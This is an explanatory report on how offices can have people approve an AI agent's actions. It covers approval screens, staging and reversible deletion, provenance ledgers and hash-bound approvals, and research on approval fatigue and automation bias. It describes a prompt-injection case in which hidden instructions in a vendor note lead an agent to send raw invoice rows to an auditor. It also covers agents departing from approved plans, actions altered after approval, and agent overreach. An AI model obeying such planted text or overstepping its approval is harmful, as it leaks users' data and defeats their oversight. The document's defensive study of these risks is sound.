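An approver can review the agent's plan before the agent starts work. For the settlement task, the plan would show which folder the agent will read and whom it will email. One decision covers many tool calls, and the associate can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. But the email doesn't exist yet, so the associate can't check the settlement figure in it. An ordinary agent may also depart from its plan, so the host has to enforce the approved version or request approval again when the plan changes.

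When an associate approves each action separately, they can see the actual email. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, each approval covers only one tool with one exact set of inputs, and it expires. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, it needs a new approval. The host also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) would either end the task or keep the action on hold. An office should usually keep the action on hold, since an associate who hasn't answered because they are in a meeting hasn't approved it.

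Bengio and colleagues describe LangChain, a programming framework that lets the approver edit an agent's tool call as well as approve or reject it. This suits client emails, because the associate can correct one figure without sending the whole task back.

The agent can also hand control back to a person. For example, it might fill in a court form and leave the lawyer to log in and submit it. This takes more of the lawyer's time than clicking "approve", but the agent never needs permission to file anything. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, had a related "watch mode", which required the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. This lets the user intervene, but it removes much of the reason for using an agent.

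For a few actions, one approver isn't enough. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys held by different people, as a bank does with a safe-deposit box. If each of two approvers independently notices a mistake with probability d, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − d)².

Two approvers who each catch 50% of problems will together catch 75% if they check independently. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, hardly more than the 50% one careful person would catch alone. A firm can make the checks more independent by giving each person a different job. When an invoice arrives with new bank details, for example, the bookkeeper can compare it with earlier invoices while a partner phones the supplier on a number already in the firm's records. A firm of twelve can do this for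 changes to bank details, but not for every client email.

### Drafts, delays and recoverable deletion

A firm needs fewer approval steps if it makes more actions reversible. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, does this through staging, which lets the agent change local files as long as the system can restore them but holds any action that would affect the outside world until the system has checked it. After an email or payment has gone out, the system can only record it and try to make up for the damage.

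A draft is the simplest form of staging. An agent could prepare twenty client letters overnight without stopping to ask for approval, and the lawyers would review each one when they were ready to send it. Similarly, accountants can let the agent add payments to a batch that a person releases at the end of the day. That person still has to check each payment, because it can be easy to miss a bad one in a long batch.

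Delayed sending gives people time to stop a message, but only if somebody looks at it during the delay. If a clinic holds appointment confirmations for fifteen minutes and shows them to the receptionist, the receptionist may catch a wrong date before it reaches the patient. Because messages go out even if nobody checks them, a delay works best for those in the "run and report" tier and shouldn't replace approval for legal advice.

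Recoverable deletion moves a file to a bin and keeps it there for a fixed period. An agent that can delete files this way, but can't empty the bin or shorten the period, could remove duplicate drafts without asking for approval. Version history offers the same protection for edits, since staff can restore the earlier text. Neither can undo a breach of confidence, because an outsider who has read a file still knows what it said.

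Other people and agents may also act on a mistake before anyone corrects it. At the fictional firm, a wrong time entry that was easy to fix on Monday may be in the billing agent's invoice to the insurer by Tuesday. The firm can keep time entries in the "run and report" tier if the billing agent uses only entries that a person has reviewed.

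## What the approver needs to see

Under the sample policy, the settlement agent can't email the client until the associate approves the message. Whether the associate catches a mistake depends largely on what the approval screen shows. An ordinary approval prompt shows only the next step, and that step can look harmless even when it completes something the user has forbidden.

### A harmless step that completes a violation

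*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and then report to the company's outside auditor. The user restricts the report to "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An approver who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

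Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself. For example, a rule that checks the recipient can stop an email to a forbidden address.

Cumulative violations can happen without an attacker. Suppose the associate wants a summary for the insurer that leaves out the firm's advice. If the agent works from an earlier note that mixed the terms with the advice, it may ask to send the right insurer a file that looks innocent but still contains the advice.

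Payment law has a simple safeguard against harm that builds up in small steps. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only if earlier payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. This works for money, but a count or total wouldn't show an approver what is in a file such as report.csv.

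### Tracing where a file came from

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval system called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Its recorder logs each tool call the agent makes, with its inputs and effects, and does not use the agent's own account of its work. From this log, the system builds a map of which files the agent copied, shared or derived from other files.

Let L(z) be the recorded sources of a file z. If the agent writes z using inputs x₁ to xₖ, the system keeps the sources of every input:

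L(z) ⊇ L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ).

The raw invoices therefore remain among the sources of report.csv, whatever the agent names the file. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may not have copied anything from a particular input. A proper file of totals would also have the raw invoices as sources, so the system must check whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

Before an important action, the system compares the expected effect with the user's original restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the record has a gap, and keeping it as a separate result prevents the system from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety.

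The approval screen follows four principles:

1. **Repeat the user's restriction.** The screen quotes "summary totals only", so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review.
3. **State the combined effect.** The screen explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.
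4. **Make every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

The screen doesn't call the email a violation. The reviewer still has to compare its effect with the restriction.

### What 80 reviewers approved

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one screen to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. The simulated tasks had up to 12 steps and covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken the user's restrictions.

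| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The action with its exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Exact inputs, the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
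| The same facts as the full log, arranged by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means more demanding work. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger.

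The ledger's advantage over the log may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences such as task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and the researchers suggest showing each link.

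The screens with more information also led people to refuse slightly more legitimate requests. This matters in an office, where unsafe requests are rare. If 10 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe and the study's rates apply, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about 3 more unsafe requests and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile for emails containing legal advice, because a wrongly refused email may delay the work by only a few minutes. The volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, since half the requests they saw were unsafe. Real reviewers would probably refuse less often, but they might also miss more unsafe requests.

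### When the record misses something

The volunteers saw correct statements of each action's effect. In real use, software has to find those effects, and a violation it misses won't appear on the screen. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested their monitor separately on 120 violations and 120 harmless requests. It flagged 107 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms, so 95.5% of its alerts were correct.

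The monitor caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier steps, it caught only 20.0% of the cumulative ones. When the recorder captured only part of the agent's activity, the figure was 63.8%. An office whose older software keeps poor logs could have the same problem.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 simulated attacks on each of two agents, blocking both violations and "unknown" cases cut the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The agents used small, older models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they suggest a sensible division of work in which software blocks clear violations and sends "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

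### Commands and their effects

A reviewer may see the exact call in a prompt and still not know what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

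The uninformative prompts showed commands but not their effects on files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. People don't report every problem, so the study can't show how often prompts fail.

Approval requests in office software can be obscure. If a clinic's agent asks to run "update_booking 4471, status 3", the receptionist has to know the codes to understand the request. A useful prompt would read "Cancel Mrs Khan's appointment on Tuesday at 10:15 and release the slot". Ordinary software should generate that sentence from the booking record, because the agent's own description could be wrong.

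Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user can review which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still decide whether to accept the changes. An accountant could similarly review a list of changed ledger entries before accepting them.

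People who carefully check what an agent writes may still pay little attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A lawyer might likewise read every word of a summary and miss that the agent would also share the folder containing it. The approval screen should therefore list changes to who can see a file as well as changes to its contents.

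### Clearer explanations and false confidence

A better explanation can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each person used an ordinary record of the agent's steps for some questions and, for others, a new screen that added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

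People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary record. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new screen, a difference of two judgements out of 48. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64 with the ordinary record. These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants. The participants were also checking finished answers, which is a different task from approving an action.

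The new screen put a green tick beside each requirement the agent treated as met in its reasoning, even when it was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. In an earlier test, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of requirements, although the tasks were not evenly matched.

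For the settlement email, putting the relevant clause next to the figure would be better than a green tick beside "Compared with the draft terms", which would reassure the associate without showing that the figure is right. The screen should also list the agent's assumptions, such as which draft it treated as the latest, since participants found these useful for spotting errors.

An incorrect statement of effect in the ledger could cause the same false confidence. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, but they didn't test incorrect statements.

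### Approving the exact action

Suppose the associate approves the email, and the agent then revises a sentence and changes the settlement figure by mistake. If the host has recorded only "client email approved", it will send the new version. The approval has to apply only to the exact email that the associate saw.

When an online payment requires strong authentication, the European Commission's regulation requires the payer to see the amount and the payee. The authentication code works only once, and only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, the code must match the total and the list of payees. An accountancy practice should also fix the amount for each payee, because swapping two suppliers' payments would leave both the total and the list unchanged.

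OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for software developers, calls the general principle "What You See Is What You Sign". It recommends a final check immediately before the action and a time limit on each approval. An agent's host can do the check with a hash, a short code calculated from data that changes if the data changes. If a is the action the associate approved and e is the action about to run, the host proceeds only if

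H(a) = H(e).

The hash should cover the recipients, the subject, the full text and the contents of every attachment. File names aren't enough, because the agent could replace a file and keep its name. A colleague could edit a linked document after the associate has approved the email, so the firm should send a fixed copy instead of a link.

This check still fails if the screen showed something different from the call. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) that software should build the approval request from the actual call. They also found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes they could measure. A firm should ask its vendor how the request is built and whether the action can change after approval. If the associate edits the email on the approval screen, the host should calculate a new hash from the edited version.

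### Who is competent to approve

An approver needs enough knowledge to recognise a mistake and enough authority to stop the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes how the software company Dayos handles internal IT requests. The company's agent investigates problems such as a failed connection between two systems and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before the agent can apply it.

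A clinic's receptionist can approve a routine appointment, but a message about changing a patient's medication needs a clinician's approval. At the law firm, the associate can check the settlement summary against the draft terms. The partner in charge should probably decide whether the insurer may see the firm's advice, and should consult the client if necessary.

The approver must also be allowed to read what the screen shows. If the usual approver is away, the host shouldn't pass the request to a colleague on the other side of an ethical wall, because the email and its sources would disclose the client's information.

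*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the approver needs an independent basis for judgement and must receive the request before the action takes effect. For the settlement email, the approver needs to open the draft terms rather than rely on the agent's assurance that it has read them.

### If nobody answers

Silence should never count as approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a review of 21 permission systems, lists "failing closed" among the established principles of access control. Failing closed, like Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, means refusing unless somebody has given permission.

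If the associate doesn't answer, the email should remain a draft. The host can send a reminder, then pass the request to a named deputy who knows the matter and has access to it.

The request should also expire. If the agent prepares the email on Friday afternoon and the opposing party sends revised terms over the weekend, the email will still match its hash on Monday, but its contents will be out of date. The host should withdraw the request if any source file has changed, and have the agent prepare a new one.

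Waiting for approval can also cause harm. If a client must accept an offer by five o'clock and a request sent to the approver at half past four goes unanswered, the client could lose the settlement. The screen should show the deadline, and the firm should arrange for someone to be available before it. Letting the agent send the email unchecked at 4:55 would remove the safeguard when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

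### Two requests for the same email

A poor request for the settlement email might look like this:

```
The agent wants to use send_email.

Reason: "I have checked the file and the summary is ready
for the client."

[Allow]   [Refuse]
```

It leaves out the recipient and the text, and the only reason comes from the agent. A better request would give the associate something to check:

```
YOU ASKED     "Read the settlement file, draft a summary,
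              email it to the client and record my time."

ACTION        Send one email. You can't take it back.
TO            Maria Okafor [full address, from firm records]
COPIES        None
ATTACHMENTS   None
TEXT          [The full email, exactly as it will go out]

EFFECT        Gives the client a summary drawn from the draft
              terms, the notes of advice and the opposing
              party's PDF [open sources]

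CHECK         Offer of £420,000: draft terms, clause 4 [open]
              Deadline of 18 December: opposing party's PDF,
              page 3 [open]
ASSUMED       The draft of 2 December is the latest

NO ANSWER     The email stays a draft. This request expires
              at 5 pm today.

[Send this version]   [Edit]   [Refuse]
```

Suppose clause 9 of the draft terms gives the deadline as 11 December. The poor request gives the associate no reason to check the date. The better one shows that the date came from the other side's PDF, so a careful associate would compare it with the terms and find the error.

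The host can fill in the recipient, attachments and list of sources from its own records. Matching each statement to a clause or page usually requires a language model, which may choose the wrong passage or miss an important fact. The screen should label those matches as suggestions and show the original text beside the email. The associate may need several minutes to read all this, which is reasonable for advice to a client but too long for a routine file note.

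## Why people stop checking

The fuller approval request for the settlement email shows that the deadline came from the opposing party's PDF. The associate still has to open the draft terms and compare the dates, which takes a few minutes. In experiments with programmers, doctors and paid testers, people often skipped checks like this or checked the wrong thing.

### Fatigue, bias and complacency

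Approval fatigue means that people check approval requests less carefully as the requests accumulate. An associate may read the first client email of the day line by line, but only glance at the fortieth before clicking "Send".

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without weighing other evidence. An associate might see a deadline of 18 December in the agent's summary and 11 December in clause 9 of the draft terms, and assume that the agent had access to a later draft.

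Automation complacency is a failure to monitor an automated process that usually works. If the agent has recorded time correctly for months, the associate may stop opening the daily list of entries.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system didn't point out. They concluded that complacency and bias overlap, since attention is central to both. Experts were susceptible as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent bias.

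This research is older than language models, and much of it used simulations of flying or process control. It also didn't cover approval fatigue, which depends on how many requests a person has already answered. An associate can show automation bias on the first request of the day, so sending fewer requests won't solve the whole problem.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare. One reason is that most of their suspicions turn out to be wrong. Suppose that four in five incorrect emails look odd to the associate, and so does one in 20 correct ones. If π is the share of emails that are incorrect, the chance that an odd-looking email really is incorrect is

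0.8π ÷ (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π)).

If half of all emails are incorrect, an email the associate suspects has a 94% chance of being incorrect. That chance falls to 14% if one in 100 emails is incorrect, and to 3% if one in 500 is. The associate is equally good at noticing odd emails in all three cases. But in the last case, the associate finds nothing in about 32 of every 33 searches, and most people would eventually stop searching.

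The other reason is that skipping the check usually has no consequences. At five client emails a day, an error rate of one in 500 means about 100 working days between errors. During that time, an associate who checks every email gets the same results as one who checks none, but works later. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

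A more reliable agent can still make the office safer, even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a better model cuts the share of incorrect emails from 2% to 0.2%, and the associate, seeing fewer errors, now catches 10% of them instead of 50%. The number of incorrect emails that reach clients falls from 10 in every 1,000 to about 2. But the approval gate used to stop one email in 100 and now stops one in 5,000, so the firm shouldn't count on it to catch a rare error that could ruin the business.

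### One dangerous command

In research published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how well people check approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

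The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, people rarely caught what the automated reviewer missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

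Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

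The testers had little reason to be careful, since the files weren't theirs. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether some people are consistently better at spotting them. Anthropic calls them professional testers but doesn't describe their programming experience, and a command that alarms a programmer may mean nothing to someone else. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its comparison omits how often the automated reviewer blocked harmless commands in the same sessions.

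Nobody has run the same experiment in a law firm or clinic. A lawyer can read an email more easily than a tester can read a command, and risks losing a client, so the catch rate would probably be higher than 13.6%. The decline over a long session seems more likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on the prompts being about code.

Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and approved 86% of these commands. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of all requests were unsafe, and volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe ones even with the least informative screen. The rare-error effect would produce this difference, but the tasks and the people also differed.

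### What a 97% approval rate means

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, although it accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose two people each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe. The first reads everything and refuses the 10 unsafe requests, along with 20 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. The second reads nothing and refuses 30 harmless requests because they arrive at inconvenient moments. Both approve 97% of their requests.

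In general, the approval rate is

(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − d),

where π is the share of requests that are unsafe, f the share of safe requests the person refuses, and d the share of unsafe requests the person refuses. If 1% of requests are unsafe, the difference between catching all of them and catching none changes the approval rate by only one percentage point. A partner who finds a rate of 97% in the firm's logs therefore learns almost nothing about whether anyone is reading the emails. To find out, the firm would have to plant some errors and count how many people catch.

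The 39% figure shows that users don't agree to everything. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, because it comes before the work starts and describes the whole job. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show how often they would notice a dangerous plan.

Anthropic's data on settings is stronger evidence that people grow tired of prompts. In that data, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Some of those users may have made a sensible choice for a project with nothing to lose, but they were no longer checking each command.

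### Doctors given wrong advice

Trials with doctors are closer to professional office work, although they involve AI advice rather than an agent's actions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

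Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. Around 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some in the flawed group never saw an error.

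The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, though it clearly didn't protect the doctors completely.

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists were shown suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

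| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against applying these percentages to ordinary practice because the AI was simulated. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time after the first 10, often enough for an alert reader to become suspicious, but most of the radiologists still followed them.

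### Citations that nobody looked up

Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings have usually skipped the simple check of looking them up. Anyone can do this with a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up.

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material, which lawyers call hallucinations. The database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British list reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases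 & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Cronkite News (2025) described an Arizona brief in which the judge called 12 of the 19 cited cases "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of the citations had case numbers and the initials of real judges on the federal court in Arizona, but the cases did not exist. These citations would have looked normal to a lawyer who only skimmed the brief.

We can't tell from these numbers how often lawyers fail to check. Charlotin's database is mostly limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out invented material that nobody noticed and filings in which lawyers used AI and caught the mistakes. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

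The number of cases is also falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 in the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring the full quarter to about 200. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

Some of the remaining errors are harder to find. Hicks warns that AI may cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, rely on a decision that a later court set aside, or concede a point that the client didn't need to give up. These mistakes look like ordinary legal writing, so a lawyer who has learned to check that every case exists could still miss them.

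### Checks that can't find the error

In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, most people checked the agent's work, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues asked each of 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic test, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

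In one accounting task, the agent had to total a member's charges, including refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not show the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

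| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following these steps. The largest drop-off was between the first two stages, where people reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

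Participants were also confident in the 43 tasks where the defect remained, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of them (79%). The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had recognised a defect. People who recognised one had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it had spent 5.8 minutes.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it's weak evidence. Still, it fits the rare-error effect, because even one success may make people relax.

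Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. They did extra checking in about 91% of tasks in both halves, so the improvement came from choosing better checks and understanding what those checks showed. Some of it may also have come from practice.

The study used short tasks with planted defects, some much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of the defects in another task. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it doesn't predict how often a lawyer would miss an error in an email.

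The pattern should still be familiar in an office. An associate may read the settlement email twice, correct a typo, and ask the agent to confirm that the dates are right. None of this would reveal that clause 9 gives a different deadline, but opening the clause would, and it would take less time than the second reading.

### Justified and unthinking reliance

It makes sense to rely on a tool that is usually right, and checking everything would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) measured good and bad reliance separately. For each of 16 questions, 46 doctors working in dermatology first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

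The researchers measured how often doctors who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often doctors who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. A doctor who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a doctor who ignored it would score the reverse. These doctors scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were using some judgement. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

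Citations made the doctors more willing to follow both good and bad advice. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so some may have called it supportive because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a link to a source on an approval screen could reassure an associate who doesn't read the source closely.

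Chanda and colleagues' counts also imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. A doctor who copied it every time would have scored higher than the doctors who thought about each answer. Unthinking reliance can produce good results if the tool is better than the person, at least on average and on test questions like these. But it lets through all the tool's errors, including 48 here where the doctor had started with the right answer.

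Reliance on a good tool may also do very little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for an AI system's wrong one in 12 cases, or 0.2%. They agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis in another 81 cases, but in all of those they had also been wrong without the AI. Counting those 81 cases as automation bias would have greatly exaggerated the problem. The low figure doesn't show that the pathologists were vigilant, because people have few chances to accept a wrong answer from a tool that is seldom wrong.

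An office has good reason to rely on its agent for a task if it has checked the agent's results on similar work and can tolerate the remaining mistakes. The fictional firm could rely on its agent for time entries after a few months of accurate ones. The agent may also have got the dates right in its last forty emails, but if those dates came from the firm's own documents, that record is little evidence that it will get the settlement deadline right from the opposing party's PDF.

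### Skill, deadlines and responsibility

Experts catch more mistakes than beginners, but they still miss many. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm should choose approvers who know the client's matter, and shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic AI user will be good at catching the agent's mistakes.

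People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Junior staff are particularly at risk because an agent can produce work they couldn't have written and don't know how to check.

The evidence on deadlines is less direct. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks suggests that a busy associate will monitor the agent less. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing, and another said they might not notice it happening. But none of the recent experiments tested whether people miss more errors when they have less time. The flawed advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which is more than many clinics allow.

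Responsibility probably makes people more careful, at least when they remember it. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more carefully. The same may be true of Anthropic's testers. However, none of these experiments compared people who were responsible for the result with people who weren't.

The court cases show that responsibility isn't enough to make people check. Lawyers answer personally for what they file, and some have been sanctioned and publicly embarrassed for filing invented cases. Pfefferkorn noted in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The briefs had neat citations and the initials of real judges, so the lawyers had no obvious reason to check them.

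## Standing rules and automated reviewers

If approvers have stopped reading the requests they receive, an office can send them fewer. It can decide some cases in advance with standing rules, each of which allows a class of actions, forbids it, or makes the agent ask every time. It can also install an automated reviewer, a second model that checks the actions an agent proposes and allows each one, blocks it, or passes it to a person.

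### Rules that people write for themselves

Someone at the firm carefully wrote the standing rules in the settlement agent's sample policy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules written by ordinary users. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and expenses. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

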